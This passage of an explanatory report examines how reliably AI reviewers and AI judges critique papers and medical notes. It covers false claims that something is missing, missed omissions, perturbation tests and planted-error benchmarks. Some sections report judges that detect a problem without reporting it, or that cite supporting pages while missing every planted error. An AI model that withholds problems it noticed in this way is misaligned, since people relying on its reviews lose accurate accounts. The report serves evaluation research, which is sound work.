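All three models are now out of date, but it is hard to tell how much their successors have improved. Kim and colleagues built an automated version of the test, in which an AI judge decides whether each criticism meets the three conditions. GPT-5.4 scored 93.8% on this version and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.5%. But GPT-5.2 scored 88.9% on it, compared with 60.0% from the scientists, so the automated scores can't be treated as estimates of the scores experts would give.

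### When several AI reviewers agree

Keeping only the claims that several AI reviewers share may not remove many false ones if the reviewers overlook the same fact for the same reason, such as a missing heading. If three reviewers each had a 10% chance of overlooking a fact, independently of one another, all three would overlook it once in a thousand times. With a shared cause, the chance that all three overlook it could be close to 10%.

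AI reviewers tend to make the same points as each other. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism of a paper with every criticism from its other reviewers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two were the same objection to the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 judged that they were in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans.

Part of this difference comes from the length of the reviews, which averaged about four points for the AI reviewers and about nine for the humans. Two reviewers who list the same four points produce 16 pairs, of which four match, or 25%. Two who list the same nine points produce 81 pairs, of which nine match, or 11%. The AI reviewers therefore reached more than four-fifths of the overlap expected from identical lists, and the humans less than a third. The comparison is rough because the number of points varied, but the difference seems real,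 though smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

The study measured overlap among all criticisms, so it doesn't show how often AI reviewers share a false absence claim. It suggests, though, that agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between humans. If no human reviewer makes the same claim, that isn't strong evidence against it. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% had not been raised by any human reviewer, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct.

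### How often human reviewers make the same mistake

Human reviewers also overlook things that a paper states. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReviewCritique, a dataset for comparing human and AI reviews of papers on language processing. Forty researchers from the field examined, sentence by sentence, 380 human reviews of 100 papers and 60 reviews that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 wrote of 20 of those papers. One type of error, Neglect, covered needless questions or criticisms from a reviewer who had overlooked something the reviewed paper explicitly states.

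Neglect occurred in 1.2% of all sentences in human reviews (140 of 11,376) and 0.8% in AI reviews (13 of 1,611). With only 13 AI cases, this difference could be chance. Among flawed sentences alone, the gap is wider (19.6% for humans and 5.8% for AI) because a larger share of the AI reviewers' sentences had some flaw (14.0%, against 6.3% for humans).

The AI reviewers of that period also had fewer opportunities to make this mistake. Du and colleagues found that these reviewers' criticisms were often so general that they would fit most papers in the field. A reviewer who asks for "more experiments", for example, hasn't said that a particular experiment is missing, so they can't be wrong about it.

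In October 2026, Song and colleagues reused these labels in a new dataset, ReviewFact, but narrowed Neglect to mean claiming that a paper lacks something it contains. They removed summaries, lists of strengths and fragments such as headings, which can hardly contain such a claim. Of the remaining 6,466 comments, 308 contained factual errors. Nearly half of these errors (145) were Neglect, and 149 were misunderstandings.

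The smaller set of comments, with 6,061 from humans and 405 from AI, changes the comparison between the two groups. It leaves out eight of the original 153 cases. If all 13 of the original AI cases remained, the AI rate would be 3.2%, higher than the human rate of about 2.2%. If all eight dropped cases were from AI reviews, the AI rate would be 1.2%. The data therefore don't establish which group makes the mistake more often.

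The comments from the Nature-family study are more recent but don't settle the question either. ReviewFact includes 40 factual errors from that study by human reviewers (roughly 2% of their comments) and 25 by AI reviewers (roughly 3%). These counts cover every kind of factual error but exclude any that the experts didn't explain in writing.

ReviewFact also allows a rough estimate of how often absence claims are wrong in practice. Song and colleagues' checking program splits each comment into simple statements and finds the one that the paper supports least. In the language-processing reviews, that statement claimed an omission in 36% of the correct comments and 56% of the erroneous ones, or about 2,210 and 174 comments respectively. So about 7% of the comments with an absence claim contained a factual error.

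That is far below the 47% in the worked example, and the formula suggests two possible reasons. If 10% of the things that reviewers looked for were truly missing, they must have overlooked less than 1% of those present. If half were missing, they could have overlooked about 8%. The second case seems more likely, because an experienced reviewer looks for what papers of that kind often lack instead of checking for everything a paper might contain. Humans wrote 94% of these comments, so a critic that follows a long checklist could do much worse. The estimate also counts a comment as correct if the experts missed its error.

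### Reviews for 22,977 submissions

At a large conference, even a low error rate affects many authors. If one in ten AI reviews at AAAI-26 had contained a false claim that something was missing, about 2,300 papers would have received such a review.

The reviewing system had some protection against such claims. It used GPT-5, with a context window of 400,000 tokens, so a conference paper would normally fit. In early tests, the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so Biswas and colleagues added the plain-text version. After drafting each review, the model reread it against the paper and flagged unsupported claims. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities. It didn't receive the papers, so it couldn't have recognised a false claim that something was missing.

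Some errors still reached the authors. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and members of the programme committee, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.22 points higher than the human ones for likelihood of containing technical errors, but also 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors in the papers. 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

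The survey also produced 320 usable written comments. The five most common complaints about the AI reviews were factual errors and misreadings, poor judgment of a paper's importance, too much attention to minor issues, excessive length and a shallow grasp of the research area. The survey had no separate count of false claims that something was missing. Authors know what their papers contain, so they can readily notice such claims, but they have a motive to dispute criticism. Participation was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

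Authors could reply to the AI review only if their paper reached the second phase. If a paper was rejected in the first phase, only the human reviewers and the senior committee members who made the decision could correct a false claim that something was missing. Most of the committee members who responded to a survey said the AI review hadn't changed their view of the paper, but 13.8% said it had. The survey doesn't show whether the points that changed their minds were correct.

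## Failing to notice what has been left out

A critic can also make the opposite mistake to a false absence claim and overlook a real gap, such as a patient's antibiotic allergy missing from a medical note. Suppose the critic has both the note and a transcript of the consultation. If the note names the wrong antibiotic, the critic can check that statement against the transcript and find the mismatch. If the note doesn't mention the allergy, nothing in it prompts the critic to look up allergies. The critic has to recognize from the transcript that the note should record the allergy, then search the whole note for it. A critic of a research paper usually has no transcript, so it also has to know what such a paper should contain.

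The attention mechanism may add to the difficulty, because a deleted sentence has no keys for a head's query to match. A model can still detect an absence indirectly. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature that the word "twitter" suppresses by drawing attention away from another token, so when the feature is active, it implicitly signals that "twitter" is absent. But this only works for words the model has learned to respond to, and many of the things absent from a text don't matter.

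### Missing lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models notice omissions in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 examples were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could solve the task by comparing them line by line.

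Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking averaged an F1 score of 69.6%, with 96.0% on numbers, 72.7% on poems and 40.0% on code. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, averaged 71.2%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that critics may struggle to find a single important omission.

Added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the texts, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in code even without the original to compare against. Inserting lines from similar poems or programs would have been a fairer test.

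To test the attention explanation, the researchers put a "missing line" marker at each gap. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. We would expect this if models need a token to attend to. But the markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader, so the result is only weak evidence about attention.

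Newer models can do far better on the simpler texts. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code, it scored 44.7% with the original prompt and 23.4% with a more general one. It found more than 90% of the missing lines with either prompt, but it listed an average of 13 lines with the first and 26 with the second, when fewer than four were missing. Its main error on code was therefore reporting lines as missing when they were not. The scores also depend on how the test is run. A first attempt went much worse, and the researchers repeated it in batches of 80 examples.

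Claude 4 Sonnet is well behind current models, and AbsenceBench's official page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models. Current models may well solve the whole test, but as Fu and colleagues point out, that wouldn't show that they can notice a missing argument or piece of evidence, because the test removes only whole lines and always supplies the original text.

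### Medical notes with one fact removed

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a more realistic case. Hospitals and vendors use AI judges to check medical notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. In three published audits of scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

The researchers needed notes that were certain to be missing a particular fact. They couldn't rely on notes written by clinicians, because an AI audit of 98 found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. Instead, a model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls audited the list. The researchers used the list to repair the note, then made flawed copies that each had one fact removed, added or altered. The repaired note served as the clean twin, the same text without the planted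 error.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempted complete removals. The main test used 495 of the finished benchmark's 500 pairs. In 202 of those 495, the flawed note has an added or altered fact. In the other 293, it omits a fact, leaving no trace in 150, a fragment in 86 and a full restatement elsewhere in 57.

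### Eight judges

Each judge received a transcript and a note. The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices: checking only accuracy or also completeness, giving a yes/no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and asking once or combining eight answers. All eight used the same GPT-family model, without reasoning and with at most 1,024 tokens per answer.

The paired score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In practice a judge has no clean version to compare against, so the last two columns show how often each design flagged single notes.

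| Design | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, yes or no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
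| Accuracy, 0 to 10, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, 0 to 10, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, 0 to 10, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, 0 to 10, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Half of these judges were told to check only accuracy, so their poor results on omissions aren't really failures. The judges that also had to check completeness did only slightly better. When asked once for a score from 0 to 10, such a judge rated the note with the missing fact lower in 27% of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half a correct answer gives 0.585.

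### Five attempted remedies

The three design choices were also the first three remedies Fox and colleagues tested. Together they raised the paired score on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634, but no design reliably distinguished a single note with an omission from a clean one. Asking the yes-or-no judge about completeness made it flag about four times as many notes with omissions, but also more than three times as many clean notes.

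A further check suggests that the completeness instruction mainly makes a judge more likely to flag any text. The researchers used 300 medical texts with no omissions, some with a wrong statement and the rest without errors. Adding the instruction raised the share of erroneous texts flagged from 88% to 97% and the share of sound texts flagged from 53% to 73%, but the judge became no better at telling them apart.

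Rewording the instructions helped in one case. The researchers' company already used a judge that was told omissions are not errors. Deleting this instruction didn't help, but deleting it and asking the judge to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. The improvement was real, since the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with either wording, but the researchers consider a false alarm rate above 10% too high for practical use.

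The fifth remedy was GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to its mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. One winning prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new ones. GEPA tested its prompts under the same limits as the eight judges, without reasoning and with short answers, so the search provides little evidence about how well better prompts could work with reasoning and longer answers.

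A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better without any of these remedies when the researchers ran two of the eight designs with it. When asked once for a score on accuracy and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. Its paired scores were 0.961 on added or altered facts and 0.683 on omissions, so it was still worse at detecting omissions. Its advantage may come partly from reasoning, which can't be fully switched off in Gemini.

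### Listing the facts and checking each one

The open question "is anything missing?" doesn't give a judge anything specific to look for. Fox and colleagues therefore built a pipeline that asks about particular facts:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 on average.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the importance of the rest.
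3. The judge checks each fact against the note and answers whether it is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A further check looks again for the facts that seem to be absent and requires quotations as evidence.
5. The program flags the note if any fact graded critical is still absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of clean notes. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. Each flag names the missing fact, so a clinician can check it without rereading the whole note.

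The last step matters because averaging would hide most of what the judge found. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share of facts present by only 2.6 percentage points, and some clean notes also fall short of a perfect score. On a held-out subset of 131 notes with omissions and 47 clean notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cut-off on the average with the same 2.1% false-alarm rate caught 7.6%.

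On the same subset, the plain judge's paired score on omissions was 0.570. Adding the list of facts to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a verdict on each fact but skips the audit, scored 0.786. About 30% of the improvement came from having the list, and the rest came from having to give a separate verdict on each fact.

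Checking for more facts isn't always better. When the pipeline also flagged notes that lacked a fact of middling importance, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

The pipeline is also poor at finding errors in what a note does contain. Its paired score on added or altered facts was 0.661, lower than the score of any of the eight simple judges, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any real fact from the note. The pipeline needs a second judge to check accuracy.

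### What more reasoning changed

One of GEPA's earlier winning prompts also told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one in a single answer. The prompt did badly at first, probably because the judge had no room to follow the instruction. Fox and colleagues then ran it with a high level of reasoning and a limit of 12,000 tokens. The judge now gave nearly every clean note a perfect 10, so they flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

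| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Critical omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more and costs about a tenth as much, but it returns only a score, so someone still has to find out what is missing.

Reasoning helped other prompts too. The next table shows paired scores on omissions in the held-out subset.

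| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Same question with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Handwritten omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA prompt that lists and checks facts | 0.546 | 0.669 |

With reasoning, the plain question did as well as the GEPA prompt. The researchers didn't test whether the plain question could also flag single notes reliably, so the GEPA prompt's results may be due more to reasoning than to its instruction to list facts. Gemini's results also suggest this. With the plain question and minimal reasoning, flagging every score below 10 would have caught 44.9% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%.

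The case for giving a separate verdict on each fact is stronger. The simpler pipeline scored 0.786 without reasoning in the checking step, well above the 0.699 that a single judge scored with both the list and high reasoning. Reasoning also didn't close the gap between omissions and other errors, because it improved the detection of added and altered facts too.

### Facts restated elsewhere

Both methods failed when the note still stated the removed fact in full elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, which is close to its false-alarm rate. In one example, an important finding is missing from the examination section, which reads as normal, but the doctor's impression later in the note still refers to it.

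Whether these are omissions is debatable. The pipeline checks whether the note contains the fact, and it does. But a clinician who reads only the examination section would be misled, and in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the one removed. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would show whether a fact is where readers will look for it rather than just somewhere in the note, but they haven't tested this.

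### Results on real notes

The researchers also tried both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on the 174 notes are probably real omissions that the panel missed, since the pipeline found about twice as many absent facts per note as it had in the benchmark.

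Cut-offs chosen on carefully repaired notes don't carry over to ordinary ones. After the researchers lowered its cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of the others. The pipeline's explanations were more reliable. It flagged 45 notes with verified omissions, and in 34 of them it named a fact that matched one of the panel's findings, according to a rough comparison of wording.

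All four authors designed the pipeline and work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools. The pipeline also resembles the process that created the benchmark, which may give it an advantage. One of the authors, a physician, examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which had given each verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. No independent clinician has confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes, and a good note can leave out some of what a patient said.

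### Failing to read or failing to ask

In most omission pairs, deleting a fact left the judge's score unchanged, so by the earlier definition the judge had not used that fact for its score even when present. But the same model could often detect the deletion when asked about that fact. Although the necessary text was in its context window, the open question didn't lead the model to use it.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) also supports this explanation. It compares how well models judge proposed answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones. Across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the score for listing from 0.26 to 0.48. When models reviewed answer lists with planted defects, they caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check for a missing answer only if it can name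 that answer. If it mostly removes bad items and rarely restores missing ones, repeated review can leave a list less complete.

A model may detect a problem and not mention it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that models given a narrow task leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. It attributes this to the task set in the prompt, because these models don't have the limited attention that causes similar lapses in people. For this reason, a model asked to critique only a paper's statistics might not mention that ethics approval is missing.

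Better questions don't fully solve the problem. The pipeline still missed about 60% of critical omissions, even though it asked about each fact it had listed and had a transcript to draw its questions from. When a paper lacks a necessary control experiment, no source document lists that experiment, so the critic has to think of it. This is closer to listing than to judging, and the Qwen models were worse at listing.

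### How people compare

People also miss omissions, but perhaps not more often than other errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. If this holds more widely, the large gap in how often AI judges catch the two kinds of error is a weakness of AI judges, not a general feature of reviewing.

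Other human results vary with the task. In one study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and found 61.8% on average, with a range of 42% to 92%. Fox and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates for any of these people, so we can't tell whether the reviewers did better than the AI methods. None of the studies tested facts restated elsewhere in a note, so people may miss those as well.

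## Testing a critic by changing its input

A critic's comments don't reveal which parts of a text it used, but anyone who can run the critic again can find out by changing the text and comparing the results. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Test | Procedure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete a passage | Whether the critique depended on the passage | Whether the critic understood it |
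| Swap | Replace a text, or part of it, with another of the same kind | Whether the comments follow the content | Which detail the critic used |
| Harmless edit | Reword or reformat without changing what the critic should judge | How much the critique changes for no good reason | Whether the critic would react to a real flaw |
| Planted error | Add a known flaw and compare with the clean twin | Recall and false alarms | Why the critic missed an error |
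| Position map | Plant comparable errors at many positions | Where recall is low | Whether position itself is the cause, if the errors also differ |

All five need several runs on the unedited text for comparison, because a critic's comments vary from run to run.

### Removing, swapping and rewording text

The blank-paper test described earlier is an extreme form of removal. Removing only what matters for one judgment is more informative. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with 508 papers from the ICLR 2024 conference in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*. GPT-4o rewrote each paper to leave out or obscure essential technical details, then scored both versions. The average soundness score, on a scale of 1 to 4, was the same to two decimal places. The overall rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell by 0.07.

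The lack of a significant fall doesn't prove that nothing changed, so Li and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any change is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Their margin for soundness was 0.5 points, which is wide for a four-point scale, but the measured change was so close to zero that a much narrower margin would probably have given the same result. This change is an average, though, so rises for some papers could have cancelled out falls for others.

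A removal test also needs a harmless edit as a control. In another part of the study, GPT-4o acted as a senior reviewer and received each paper with its human reviews and the authors' reply. Removing the technical details raised the overall score by 0.09 to 0.48 points, depending on the prompt. Exaggerating a paper's novelty or adding typos raised it by nearly the same amounts. The cause was probably something all three edits shared, such as GPT-4o's rewriting of the text. Having GPT-4o rewrite the papers without changing their content would have tested this.

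Deletions can leave traces too. If a tester removes Equation 5 but leaves a sentence that refers to it, the critic can detect the gap even if it never used the equation. The tester should also remove such references, and fill the space with neutral text if the change in length might affect the critique.

Swapping entries is a useful test when a critic has to match one text against another. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model checked a table of facts that people had taken from ten sources. The researchers swapped the entries of two columns, as well as rows, so that facts stood beside the wrong source. The model reported none of the 40 incorrect cells and cited page numbers to support them. The test was small, but it shows that a critic can cite pages even when it misses every error.

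### Counting only the right reason

A critic may object to a flawed text for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested for this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using 48 cases in which one internet standard had replaced another. In each case, the judge received a question about which document specified something on a given date, an answer that cited the replaced document, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. They counted the error as caught only if the judge named the cited document and objected that it had been replaced.

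The judges also received three kinds of correct answer: those that cited the new document, those that cited the old document but gave a date before the replacement, and those that cited an old document that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

When the answer correctly cited the new document, Gemini 3.1 Pro still raised some objection in 22 of 48 cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B each did so in 19. None of these objections was about the document having been replaced. Counting every objection would therefore make it seem that these judges often mistake current documents for outdated ones. It would also give them credit for irrelevant objections to flawed answers. In a pilot where Gemini had only the citation, it objected to all 24 flawed answers but gave the right reason for 11. When the judges had both texts, requiring the right reason changed the number of flawed answers caught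 by at most one per judge, so this requirement matters most when a critic lacks the evidence it needs.

A critic can give the right reason for rejecting an answer merely out of habit. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 flawed answers for the right reason, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 answers whose date made the old document correct. It apparently objected to old documents regardless of the date. Judged by recall alone, it would have looked about as good as the leading models.

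Shah and colleagues then gave the judges a line from an official record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every flawed answer. The researchers next let the judges keep both texts but deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with a warning that the record was incomplete |
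|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Whether a critic uses a passage can therefore depend on what else is in the context window. The texts were only titles, dates and abstracts, so length doesn't explain the losses. A judge that only repeats an official record is no more useful than a simple lookup, even though trusting the record is reasonable. The warning also led to wrong rejections. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of the 48 amended documents when it had only the texts, none when it had the incomplete record, and 8 again when the warning was added.

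The judges raised no objection in most of the cases they missed, but a judge can detect a problem without reporting it. When the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases. The other judges used it in three or fewer.

### How many errors a position map needs

A position map shows how recall varies across a document. To compare two positions with recalls p₁ and p₂, a tester needs roughly this many planted errors at each:

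n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For recalls of 70% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90.

| Recall at the two positions | Planted errors needed at each |
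|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 39 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 70% and 60% | 353 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,372 |

Mapping recall at ten positions would take about 900 errors, or 90 per position, to detect differences of 20 points. Ten positions form 45 pairs, so if recall were the same everywhere, about two pairs would still look significantly different by chance. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 190 errors per position. Errors in the same paper aren't fully independent, which raises it further.

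Planting the same error at both positions, in separate copies, is more efficient. If moving an error from the first position to the second turns a catch into a miss in 25% of cases and a miss into a catch in 5%, about 56 errors are enough to detect the 20-point difference. But most errors belong in a particular place. A wrong sample size in the methods section, for example, is a different error from one in the discussion. Testers can avoid this problem by reordering parts that stand on their own, such as appendices, patient notes or code files.

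Among published tests, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is easily large enough, with 4,123 planted errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. That would give about 412 errors for each tenth of a document, enough to detect a difference of 10 points. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in AI papers, or about 116 per tenth. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 errors, enough to compare about seven positions, although some of these errors involve changes in several places. The 357 errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* would be enough to compare three positions, but only if a tester pooled two research fields and four types of error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors. With 50 in each half of the papers, a tester could detect only a difference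 of about 27 points or more.

Errors at different positions may differ in kind, so size alone isn't enough. Abstracts tend to contain main claims and appendices details, so a map based on these collections could show the effect of importance instead of position.

*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested two reward models by varying the position of errors in long answers. GPT-4o, which writes out its assessment, did worst on errors in the middle and generally got worse as answers grew longer. A Skywork model that only produces a score was less sensitive to length but did best on errors near the end. The researchers suggest this is because the answers in its training pairs differed mostly in their later parts. The two kinds of critic may therefore need separate tests of where they miss errors.

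### What the planted-error benchmarks found

The four planted-error benchmarks on research papers gave these results.

| Benchmark | Papers | Planted errors | Best recall | False alarms measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Psychology | 100 | 71% | No |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Astrophysics and machine learning | 357 | 70.6% and 81.1% | Yes |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 713 | 39.1% | No |
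| Teo and colleagues | AI conferences | 1,164 | Over 70% on main claims | No |

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten papers, drawing on a list of 62 types. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught the most, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught the fewest, at 30. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100. The seven errors that none of them caught were all omissions, such as the removal of one paper's statements about pre-registration and about having reported all measures and exclusions.

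High recall partly reflects long reviews. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and Reviewer3 about 12. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, so pooling them would leave about 364 comments to check per paper, many of them duplicates. Without a measure of false alarms, we can't tell how many were worth reading. Litvak scored the comments with a language model and checked only some of the results by hand, so differences of a few errors between systems aren't meaningful.

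*Auditing AI peer reviewers* has the strongest design of the four. For each of 30 recent preprints, the researchers made one clean copy and three copies with up to four errors each. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general issues, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve systems reviewed the papers, though one reviewed only the astrophysics set. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, did best on astrophysics. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on machine learning, but its lead over Skepthical could be due to chance. The best systems found 57 to 73% of the subtle errors.

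A clean copy of a real paper may contain mistakes, so an objection to it isn't necessarily a false alarm. The researchers used language models, calculations and the cited papers to decide which objections were clearly wrong. For most systems, fewer than 10% were clearly wrong. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are shares of objections, so they can't be compared directly with false-alarm rates that measure the share of sound texts flagged, such as those for the clinical notes.

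Xi and colleagues deliberately made their benchmark hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote errors that undermined a paper's claims. Each model then tried to find its own errors, and the researchers discarded the ones it found. After this and other filters, 1,560 of Gemini's 4,025 errors and 632 of GPT-5's 9,154 remained, and the final benchmark uses 713 of these. Five models could each return up to ten passages per paper, in order of importance. GPT-5 included the error in 39.1% of cases and ranked it first in 9.0%. Because of the filtering, these figures are a poor guide to how many ordinary errors GPT-5 would find. A model also gets credit for returning the right passage even if it doesn't correctly explain the error, so some successes may have been lucky.

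In the Contradiction Benchmark, Teo and colleagues mapped how each paper's claims and evidence depended on one another, then planted contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Their reviewing system, based on Claude Sonnet 4, found over 70% of the contradictions of main claims, counting a contradiction as found if any of four reviews caught it. Recall was generally lower for less central points. This is reassuring if the critic prioritizes important points, but main claims also tend to appear several times in a paper, which makes contradictions of them easier to find.

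A larger comparison of reviewing systems gives similar overall results. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system found 71.6% of the errors in a 24-paper subset, where an error counted as found only if the system quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong. It found 83.3% of false claims but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a reversed sign. Changes of only a few tokens seem especially hard to catch, although some of these edits may also have been too minor to report.

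### Planted errors and real mistakes

These benchmarks would overstate recall if planted errors were easier to find than real ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, and making a harder set required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. An inserted passage may also stand out because of its style. When Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their contradictions, the raters found that 34% didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences, but only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

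Their system did much worse on real mistakes. They tested it on papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint site, using the authors' comments to identify the error. Its review matched the comment in 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% when a similar concern also counted. Planted errors are probably easier to find, but that explains only part of the difference. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in AI papers. Some comments were also too vague for a fair comparison. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9, and a review that raised doubts about the same lemma did not count as a match under the stricter scoring.

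Some planted errors may not be errors, which would lower measured recall. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not to be errors. If that sample is typical, a perfect critic would score somewhere between 82.5% and 95%, so a score of 71.6% is closer to the maximum than it looks. They also warn that a language model may tend to plant the kinds of error that other language models notice.

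Using more than one source of errors reduces this problem. In Xi and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had written and 30.9% of its own. Part of that difference comes from the filter, which had already removed the GPT-5-written errors that GPT-5 could find. Testers could also have experts write some of the errors, or copy the pattern of mistakes described in published corrections.

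The mix of planted error types can also be matched to the mix in real documents. He et al. compared their planted errors with 187 errors in 50 real financial documents. General mistakes, such as impossible dates, made up 54.5% of the real errors and 42.9% of the planted ones. GPT-4o found 79% of general errors, 52% of errors that required financial knowledge and 57% of errors that required reasoning. Weighting these figures by the real mix raises its overall recall only from about 65% to 68%. But weighting can't correct for planted errors being easier to find than real errors of the same type.

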